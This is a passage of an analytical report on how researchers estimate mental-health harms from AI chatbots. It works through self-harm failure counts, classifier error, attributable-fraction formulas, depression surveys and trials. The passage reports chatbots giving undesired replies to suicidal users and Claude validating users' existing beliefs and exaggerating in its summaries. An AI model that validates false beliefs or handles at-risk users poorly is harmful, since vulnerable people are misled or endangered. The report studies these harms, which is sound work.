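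They also estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, assuming its users talk about the same things as Claude's. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any type. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for healthcare and wellness.

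The mix of topics can greatly change a chatbot's overall rate. Suppose the rate is 0.5% for software, 8% for relationships and 2% for everything else. A chatbot with 40% of its conversations about software and 5% about relationships has an overall rate of 1.7%. With 5% about software and 40% about relationships, the overall rate is 4.3%, even though the chatbot behaves identically on every topic. An analyst who wants to apply Claude's rates to a companion chatbot should therefore weight the rate for each topic by that topic's share of the companion chatbot's conversations.

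The study also suggests that user complaints would be a poor way to find these harms. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers cannot tell whether Claude changed, people trusted it more, or different people were giving feedback.

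### The US self-harm estimate, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's percentages and public statistics on chatbot use to estimate how many US chatbot conversations involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how many bad replies the chatbots give in them.

ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18% of its users are American, which makes 25 million. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so the researchers scaled the 25 million up to 34 million American users of all chatbots. By December 2025, ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users and a smaller share of traffic, and the same calculation gives 243 million American users.

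They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week, which gives 51,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end.

The estimate of failures multiplies the number of conversations by an assumed share of undesired replies. That share drops after OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and again after its update in October.

The table reconstructs the calculation, assuming that ChatGPT still had 75% of traffic in January 2025 and that the number of users grew linearly within each year.

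| Period | Average weekly US users | Relevant conversations | Share of failures | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51 million | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 119 million | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 189 million | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 227 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 158 million | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

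These totals match the published ones after rounding. Failures rose more slowly than relevant conversations, so the researchers class the trend as "mitigating".

Failures increased in 2025, but nearly 80% of that year's failures happened before August. On these assumptions, failures rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to 640,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 130,000 in December, when there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two annual totals misses reversals of this kind.

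### How well the assumptions hold up

The estimate applies ChatGPT's rate of users with relevant conversations to every chatbot, but other chatbots had about 37% of the estimated users by December 2025. If their rate were half of ChatGPT's, the total for that month would be 18% lower, and if it were double, the total would be 37% higher. These errors are tolerable for a national total, but they could be much larger for teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues note that Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers and lets users talk to invented characters, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

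The estimate assumes that the 0.15% rate OpenAI measured in 2025 had been constant since January 2024, so the threefold growth in relevant conversations comes entirely from growth in users. Relevant conversations grew 4.6-fold if the 2024 rate was 0.10%, and 2.3-fold if it was 0.20%. A survey that the researchers cite found that the share of US adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and December 2025. This hints at slower growth, although health information is a much broader category than suicidal thoughts.

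OpenAI's percentage is a weekly count of users, so someone who has five relevant conversations in a week counts once, and someone who continues the same conversation for five weeks counts five times. Each of the 12.3 million "conversations" is therefore one user in one week. If each affected user showed signs in 4 weeks of the year, the total represents about 3.1 million people. If each did so in 26 weeks, it represents about 470,000.

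The estimate of 243 million users is also doubtful. It would mean that about 70% of Americans of all ages use a chatbot every week, yet only 57% of adults in the survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed used generative AI for any personal purpose. The estimate probably double-counts people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini. If these people confide in both chatbots, the double-counting distorts a count of conversations less than a count of people.

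OpenAI counted only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the estimate is meant to cover anyone who seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including people who hurt themselves without wanting to die. The number of relevant conversations could therefore be several times higher than OpenAI's count.

The weakest assumption is that models fail as often in real use as they do in tests. OpenAI selected its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A reply also fails the test if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, which covers more than encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They disagreed about roughly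 a quarter of the replies, which is three times the 8% failure rate that the estimate assumes for late 2025.

Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Share of failures | Failures if this applied to 12 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages that clearly indicate risk | 2.8% | 340,000 |
| Longer simulated conversations | 44% | 5.3 million |
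| Real conversations, some of which an earlier model had handled badly | 64% | 7.7 million |

The last test measures whether a model can recover when a conversation has already gone wrong, so it isn't a valid way to estimate ordinary failures. The first two results still differ 16-fold, and it isn't obvious which is closer to real use.

The improvement over time is better supported, at least for autumn 2025. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real conversations after the October update, which is close to the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. The larger drop from 60% to 8% is harder to justify. When clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model before August, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If GPT-4o's rate was 60%, the October model's would be 29%. Failures in the last three months of 2025 would then total 1.3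 million instead of 0.4 million, with about 450,000 in December alone, still fewer than in July.

### Why rare events are hard to measure

The 0.15% itself may be wrong, because a classifier that is almost always right can still make more false alarms than correct detections when the thing it looks for is rare. Two numbers describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate combines correct detections and false alarms:

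**measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving this for the true rate gives the standard correction:

**true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity gives a measured rate of 0.15%, it has flagged 1,500 users per million. About 1,000 of them are false positives, because the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unaffected users. The other 500 are real cases. Since the classifier finds 80% of real cases, there are about 625 in total, and the true rate is about 0.06%. If specificity were 99.85% instead, all 1,500 flags would be false positives and the true rate would be zero.

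The accuracies in this table are illustrative, since OpenAI's post does not give the real ones.

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | True rate at 80% sensitivity | True rate at 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.19% | 0.30% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 99.85% | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

For a chatbot with 800 million users, a change of 0.15 percentage points in specificity can therefore change the estimated number of affected users from 1.5 million a week to zero. If the true rate were 0.06%, the US estimate of relevant conversations in 2025 would fall from 12 million to about 5 million.

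OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it does not say whether it corrected the published percentages for false alarms. If it did, the true figure could be close to 0.15%, and correcting it again would make the estimate less accurate.

The classifier's errors could be far larger than the sampling error, so a larger sample would not solve the problem. Anthropic's figure of 0.076% represents about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations, and random sampling alone would rarely move it by more than 6%. The study's confidence intervals cover only this sampling error. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this measure still counts it as agreement when the classifier rates a moderate conversation as severe. If the classifier made that mistake with one in ten of the truly moderate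 conversations about reality, the errors would make up more than half of the 1,140 conversations rated severe. However, the initial screening kept only about 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so the published rates may be about a tenth too low.

Missed cases are hard to find. In the example with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the classifier misses about 125 real cases among 998,500 unflagged users, or 1 in 8,000. Clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 80,000 of these users to find ten missed cases. Checking flagged conversations is much less work, but the only errors it reveals are false alarms.

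A classifier's purpose also affects how accurately it can be used for counting. Anthropic's suicide classifier triggers a banner with helpline numbers, and it deliberately flags fictional scenes about suicide as well as real distress. This is sensible for protecting users, because an unnecessary banner does little harm, but a count of users in distress based on the same flags would include people writing fiction.

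Classifier errors can also create a false trend. If the true rate stays at 0.06% but a new version of the classifier lowers specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%, the measured rate rises from about 0.15% to 0.25%. For reasons like this, OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

### From a bad reply to an injury

A bad reply causes an injury only if the user believes it or is moved by it, acts differently as a result, and suffers an injury that would not have happened otherwise, so even a perfect count of bad replies would not give the number of injuries. Nobody has measured the probability of this sequence for suicide, and the total depends almost entirely on it. If 1 in 100,000 of the 4 million failures in 2025 led to a death that would not otherwise have occurred, chatbots caused 40 deaths in the US that year, and if 1 in 10,000 did, they caused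 400. Just under 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so the probability must be well below 1 in 80, but that leaves a very wide range.

An estimate of net harm should count the benefits of good replies. The US estimate implies that chatbots responded acceptably in about 8 million relevant conversations in 2025. If 1 in 100,000 of these prevented a death and 1 in 100,000 of the failures caused one, chatbots prevented 80 deaths and caused 40.

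An injury can also follow a conversation that no test would mark as a failure. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to a therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died. A chatbot might reply to such a person with sympathy and a helpline number every time and still make them less likely to tell someone who could step in. Or the person might have told nobody even without the chatbot. Researchers can't tell which is true from the chat log alone.

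After a death, the company may notice only that the user stopped writing, and the coroner may never learn about the chatbot. Lawsuits can bring the chat records and the coroner's findings together. A California court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. But families who sue are a small and unusual group, so these cases can show how a chatbot might contribute to a death but not how often it does.

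Delusions are also hard to attribute to a model because the user may have held the belief before the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude distorted reality mostly by validating users' existing beliefs, and seldom by inventing false information. Some of these users would have held the same beliefs without Claude, though perhaps less firmly.

### What outside researchers would need

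Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes the researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." To check a figure like 0.15%, outsiders would need at least the following:

- the exact definition and the instructions that the classifier follows, which Anthropic has published for its disempowerment study;
- the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, from human ratings of both flagged and unflagged conversations;
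- separate counts of people, conversations and weeks, broken down by age and country;
- the share of bad replies in a random sample of real conversations;
- repeated measurements with the same version of the classifier.

OpenAI may already have some of this information. ChatGPT lets adults name a trusted contact whom it can alert if they seem at risk of self-harm. OpenAI says a small team of trained people reviews the situation before ChatGPT sends an alert. The share of proposed alerts that this team rejects would be a useful estimate of the false alarm rate, and OpenAI could publish it without exposing any conversation.

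Outsiders also need to be able to ask their own questions of the data, because a company's reports can leave out whole subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports from two AI companies do not mention erotic conversations, although journalists and researchers have documented many. The companies may have included them in a broader category, but an analyst could not use these reports to study dependence on AI lovers.

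Public collections of conversations avoid this problem but are too small for studying rare events. The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, combines 24,521 conversations from seven datasets. At the rate Anthropic found, only about 19 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from those who don't.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a compromise that the company piloted with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only grouped results. They were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 190 conversations with severe potential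 for reality distortion, which is enough for a rough estimate, but none of the three groups set out to measure how common such harms are.

The arrangement makes mistakes hard to catch, because nobody can read the conversations behind a surprising result. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public dataset, but some questions that worked there gave misleading answers on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when asked to identify a problem in each conversation, Claude will name one every time unless the question allows the answer "none". Claude's summaries also tend to exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The appendix recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, as Sharma and colleagues did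 for their main rates.

Such a system drops any group with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise this minimum substantially. The rule protects the privacy of people whose stories might identify them, but it could also remove the rarest and most severe cases from the results. The pilot also left out business customers and products that other companies build on Claude, so it could not have detected harm to their users.

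Linking conversations to injuries would require following the same people over time, but each study in the pilot used a separate random sample. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree to share both their chats and their health records, though they would need a great many volunteers. If OpenAI's rate applied to 100,000 volunteers, about 150 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and far fewer would go on to harm themselves.

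## Surveys, experiments and the attributable fraction

Unlike chat logs, surveys and experiments can measure people's health directly. They can also compare heavy users with light users or non-users, which the Danish psychiatric records did not allow. They provide the best evidence on the third factor of the accounting formula, the share of cases that the model caused. So far nearly all of them concern depression, loneliness and dependence.

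### From a table of 1,000 people to a formula

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, 200 of whom use a chatbot every day. Over a year, some of them become depressed:

| | People | New cases of depression | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

The *relative risk* (RR) is 15% / 10% = 1.5. If daily use caused the whole difference, then without it the daily users would have had the same 10% risk as everyone else, and 20 of them would have become depressed instead of 30. Daily use would then have caused 10 of the town's 110 cases, or 9.1%, a share called the *population attributable fraction*.

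According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, Levin introduced a formula in 1953 that gives the same answer from the relative risk and the share of people exposed, p:

**fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))**

We can derive it by setting the risk without exposure to 1 unit. Everyone has this 1 unit of risk, and each exposed person has an extra RR − 1. The average risk is therefore 1 + p(RR − 1), of which p(RR − 1) is due to the exposure. For the imaginary town, dividing the part due to exposure by the average risk gives 0.2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 9.1%.

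The formula needs only two numbers, so it is tempting to apply it to any published association.

### Daily AI use and depression

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant survey, with answers from 20,847 adults in April and May 2025. Of these adults, 10.3% used AI at least daily. The survey included the PHQ-9, a nine-question checklist scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of scoring 10 or more, after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area.

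Putting 0.103 and 1.3 into Levin's formula gives 3.0%. In the survey, 26.5% of people scored 10 or more. If the same were true of the roughly 265 million adults in the US, about 70 million would be depressed, and AI would have caused 3.0% of these cases, or 2.1 million. But this calculation contains two arithmetical errors, apart from the question of whether AI use causes depression at all.

One error is to treat an odds ratio as a relative risk. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Among daily users 32.0% were depressed, against 25.9% of everyone else, so the unadjusted relative risk is 32.0 / 25.9 = 1.24. The unadjusted odds ratio is (32.0 / 68.0) / (25.9 / 74.1) = 1.35. The two measures are almost equal for rare outcomes, but the odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk of common ones. If b is the risk in the comparison group, an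 approximate conversion is

**RR = OR / (1 − b + b × OR)**

The adjusted odds ratio was 1.29, which converts to a relative risk of about 1.20. Levin's formula then gives 2.0% instead of 3.0%.

The other error is to use an adjusted relative risk in Levin's formula at all. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) examines the formula's bias under *confounding*, which occurs when something else affects both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose another town has 1,000 people, 200 of them isolated. Without chatbots, the isolated people would have a 40% risk of depression and the other 800 a 10% risk. Isolated people are more likely to use a chatbot daily, and daily use multiplies anyone's risk by 1.5.

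| | People | Cases | Cases without daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, daily users | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Isolated, others | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Not isolated, daily users | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| Not isolated, others | 700 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 160 |

Daily use caused 25 of the 185 cases, or 13.5%. Levin's formula still gives 9.1%, because it ignores the fact that many daily users were at high risk to begin with. Miettinen's formula avoids this by using the share of cases who were exposed, c, instead of the share of the population:

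**fraction = c × (RR − 1) / RR**

Of the 185 cases, 75 were daily users, which makes c 40.5% and the fraction 13.5%, the correct answer.

In the real survey, 688 of the 5,485 people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, so c is 12.5% and the attributable fraction is 2.1%. The choice of formula makes little difference here because the adjustment was small. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.15 to 1.46, gives an attributable fraction between 1.2% and 2.9%. A fraction of 2.1% would still mean about 1.5 million depressed adults.

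The comparison group also includes people who use AI several times a week. The 2.1% is therefore an estimate of what would happen if daily users cut back to the habits of everyone else, not if AI disappeared.

### Does AI use cause the depression?

The calculation so far assumes that AI use causes depression. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit this explanation, but would fit equally well if depression led people to use AI, or if neither caused the other.

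A small effect of depression on AI use could also produce these data. About 12.5% of the depressed respondents used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of the rest. If depression prompts 3 in every 100 people who have it to start using AI daily, that explains the whole unadjusted gap, and the attributable fraction is zero.

Faulty memory could also make the association spurious. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson points out that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology. It could be enough for 3 in every 100 depressed respondents to say "every day" when they used AI a few times a week. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist, adds that an unmeasured factor such as social isolation could explain both the AI use and the depression.

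Ferguson also argues that the correlations, even if real, are "so trivial in size as not to be worth worrying about". That is reasonable for one person, since daily users scored only about 1 point higher on the 27-point scale than people who never used AI, but a small effect on tens of millions of people can add up to more than a million cases. His doubts about whether the effect exists are a much better reason to leave these cases out of a total.

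The *E-value* measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association completely:

**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

For a relative risk of 1.20, the E-value is 1.20 + √0.24, or about 1.7. (Using the odds ratio by mistake gives 1.9.) To explain the whole association, a confounder would have to be linked to both daily AI use and depression by relative risks of at least about 1.7, or more weakly to one and more strongly to the other. A confounder that meets this minimum may still explain only part of the association.

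Loneliness could easily explain the survey result on its own. Suppose that 34% of daily users are lonely, compared with 20% of other people, and that loneliness triples the risk of depression. Taking a non-lonely person's risk as 1, the average risk is 0.66 + 0.34 × 3 = 1.68 for daily users and 0.80 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.40 for the others. The ratio is 1.20, the same as in the survey, even though AI has no effect in this example.

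Why people use AI may matter more than how often they use it. Perlis and colleagues found that personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. In a commentary on the survey, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, Lee (2026) argues that "personal use" is too broad a category because it covers practical questions, requests for advice and conversations for company. Lee predicts that companionship will have the strongest link to depression.

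*Beyond Frequency*, a later survey of Chinese university students, only partly supports this prediction. It found no association between depressive symptoms and overall frequency of use. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.04), but so did those who used it for writing (0.06) or programming (0.06). Those who used it to search for information had fewer (−0.09). Programming with AI seems unlikely to cause more depressive symptoms than confiding in it, so these coefficients may largely reflect differences between the students who use AI for each purpose.

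The American association was significant among people aged 25 to 64, but not among 18- to 24-year-olds or people over 65. The survey left out people under 18, so an analyst should not apply the 2.1% to them.

### Following the same people over time

Measuring AI use first and depression later makes it easier to tell which came first. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, did this with an earlier set of surveys, from June 2024 to January 2025. It used *target trial emulation*, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would like to run and then imitate it as closely as possible with data on people who made their own choices. The imaginary trial compared adults who used AI at least several times a week with adults who used it less or not at all.

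At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the others (95% confidence interval 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher), which is no evidence of harm. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' conclusion that confounding may explain the earlier survey findings and that average effects on the population are probably modest.

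A modest average effect can still produce a large total. In the 2025 survey, a difference of 1.1 points in average score corresponded to a difference of 6.1 percentage points in the share of people with at least moderate depression. At that ratio, the confidence interval ranges from about 5 fewer to 3 more cases per 100 frequent users. Frequent users made up 15% of the sample, equivalent to about 40 million American adults. The result is therefore compatible with anything from 2 million fewer cases of depression to 1.3 million more, so the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

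Only 16.3% of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up. The study would have missed some harm if people who became depressed were less likely to return, especially if this difference was larger among frequent users. It was also too small to detect rare reactions. If 15% of the 3,109 people who returned were frequent users, a severe reaction that affects 1 in 1,000 users would probably not have occurred even once among those roughly 470 people.

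Companion chatbots might be more harmful than AI in general. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Initial intensity of use had no significant direct association with later well-being. But people who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with slightly lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. The indirect effect was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of initial use.

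The claim in the paper's title that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being is slightly too strong, because the researchers measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to chatbots. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents that supports this direction of effect. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

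### What randomised trials found

A randomised trial assigns participants to chatbots at random, so lonely people cannot choose to join one group. But the two largest trials compared one kind of chatbot use with another, so they did not measure the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent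 on the chatbot. The coefficients for loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. Loneliness and socialising both fell a little overall during the four weeks, though Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't provide the risk among unexposed people that is needed to calculate an attributable fraction.

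In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendlier chatbots do more harm. They altered the internal activity of an open-weight model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation with one version every weekday for four weeks. Some people discussed emotional subjects and others politics.

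The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health. People who discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotion group did no worse and the politics group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This is tentative, since they did not randomise people between the single conversation and the month of conversations.

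The trial did find signs of attachment. Warmer versions made people sadder about ending the conversations and more interested in AI companionship in the future. The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependence. They report a *number needed to harm*, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups, of 23. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points.

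The figure of 23 could help to estimate how much a company's choice of a warm personality adds to dependence, if later research shows that people with this pattern go on to suffer. Dividing ChatGPT's billion users by 23 would be a mistake, because the pattern comes from four weeks of ratings and is not a diagnosis, and the comparison group also used a chatbot, only a colder one.

A few smaller trials compared chatbots with something else:

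- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.
- *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a three-week trial of a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in both chatbot groups compared with the group that got nothing.
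- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks. It improved positive emotions but had no effect on negative ones.

The ChatGPT result comes closest to testing an ordinary chatbot against no chatbot, and it points to a benefit. Some of that benefit may come from expectations, because participants know whether they are getting any help. The word-game trial, with about 90 people in each group, was too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.4 standard deviations, and every effect in the two big trials was far smaller than that.

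Taken together, the trials do not support including a large average worsening of mood or loneliness in the total harm. But they cannot rule out harm from years of heavy use. Nobody has randomly assigned people to spend five hours a day with a chatbot, and doing so would be hard to justify.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes people's exposure in a way that resembles randomisation. When a company replaces a model overnight, for example, all its users get the new one, regardless of how lonely they are. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new regulations and changes to safety filters in the same way.

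Researchers usually analyse such events by *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that the share of posts mentioning loneliness rises from 4% to 7% in one group after an event, and from 4% to 5% in a comparison group. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied the method to the posts of Reddit users who had mentioned "my Replika", a popular AI companion. They took each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum, and compared them with the posts of similar users who used other AI tools or none. The Replika users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They also wrote more about grief and about other people, which the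 researchers regard as partly positive.

The assumption behind the method is doubtful here, because people choose when to start using a companion. Someone might start just after a divorce, when their posts would have become sadder anyway. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot fix this if the divorce came after those posts. The first post may also come long after first use.

Studying sudden changes that a company makes to its product avoids this problem. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) used an update that altered the personality of users' AI companions, and found that users mourned and their mental health got worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) used OpenAI's abrupt replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the same way, but covered only the first 48 hours and studied attachment rather than health.

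These studies estimate the effect of losing a familiar chatbot, which isn't the opposite of the effect of having one. People might feel worse after an update because the old version had been good for them, or because they had come to depend on it. The distress is a harm in either case, and an analyst could reasonably count it, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot did more good than harm in the months before the update.

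A large cohort study would be slower but would measure the right thing. Parikh and colleagues sketch one for 13- to 17-year-olds that would define a new case of depression as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the teenage version of the PHQ-9. Researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, family background, social media use and friendships, and record chatbot use with questionnaires and software on the teenagers' phones.

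A cohort study of chatbot use and depression in teenagers would have to be very big. Suppose that 8% of teenagers develop depression in a year, that daily chatbot use raises this to 9.6% (a relative risk of 1.2), and that a tenth of teenagers use chatbots daily. Researchers would need about 29,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with no confounding and no dropouts. As of April 2026, nobody had set up a long-term cohort linking AI use to health.

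### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Even in a perfect study, the attributable fractions for a harm with several causes can add up to more than 100%. In the earlier example of psychosis among people who both took a drug and confided in a chatbot, removing the chatbot would have prevented 60% of cases and removing the drug 90%, which adds up to 150%. The total has no upper limit. Suppose that 100 people die by suicide, and that each death required severe depression, the loss of a job and a chatbot that discouraged the person from talking to their family. Removing any one of these would have prevented all 100 deaths, so each has an attributable fraction of 100% and the three add up to 300%.

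Some statisticians prefer attributable fractions that add up to the combined fraction for all the causes. Columbia Public Health describes a method that removes the causes one at a time, counts the cases each removal prevents, and averages the results over every possible order. In the psychosis example, the illness rate per 1,000 people was 10 with both exposures, 4 with the drug alone and 1 with the chatbot alone. We assume that nobody would have become ill with neither.

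| Order of removal | Cases credited to the chatbot | Cases credited to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, then drug | 6 | 4 |
| Drug, then chatbot | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The chatbot's share is now 35% and the drug's is 65%, which add up to 100%. This is useful for dividing a budget or a court award, but the share of cases that would disappear without the chatbot is still 60%. An estimate of how much harm chatbots have caused should use the 60%, even though it overlaps with the drug's 90%.

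Sums of attributable fractions can also be too high because of a mistake in the calculation. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have another that triples it, and nobody has both. Levin's formula gives 16.7% and 37.5%, a total of 54.2%, although the exposures together cause only 44.4% of cases. The total is too high because the formula treats everyone without the exposure in question as having the lowest risk, when many of them have the other exposure. The paper wrongly presents the excess as a general property of attributable fractions. Miettinen's formula gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct 44.4%.

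### Hastened deaths and the probability of causation

A person may also die sooner because of an exposure yet not count towards the attributable fraction. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish two kinds of case that are often both called "attributable". An *excess case* is someone who would not have fallen ill by the end of the study without the exposure. An *etiologic case* is someone whose illness the exposure helped to cause, including anyone who would otherwise have fallen ill later in the study.

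They imagine 24 soldiers who develop leukaemia within 20 years of witnessing a nuclear test, 6 of them in the last 5 years. If the radiation made everyone's leukaemia appear 5 years early, only those 6 would have been free of it at 20 years without the test. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%, but the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. If the radiation instead caused 6 cases and had no effect on the other 18, the excess fraction and the share of cases it contributed to are both 25%. A comparable group of unexposed soldiers would be expected to have 18 cases either way, so case counts could not distinguish the two explanations.

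The attributable fraction is not the probability that an exposure contributed to a particular person's illness. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls confusing the two a common fallacy. At best, the fraction among exposed people, (RR − 1) / RR, is a lower bound on that probability. Courts sometimes use this fraction when deciding whether causation is more likely than not. *Epidemiological evidence in law* explains, in a comment on a South Korean smoking case, that a relative risk above 2 puts the probability above 50% if the person is typical of those studied, but a relative risk below 2 does not mean the probability is below 50%. If the relative risk of 1.20 for daily AI use were causal, the lower bound for a depressed daily user would be 17%, and the true probability could be much higher.

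The gap between net effect and gross harm is especially wide when an exposure helps some people and hurts others. Suppose that 100 people in a large group of users would die by suicide in a world without chatbots, and that chatbots prevent 8 of these deaths and cause 4 others. A perfect study would show 96 deaths instead of 100, and it would be correct to conclude that chatbots save lives on balance, even though they caused 4 of the 96 deaths. Surveys and trials estimate the net effect, so a finding of no average effect cannot show that gross harm is zero.

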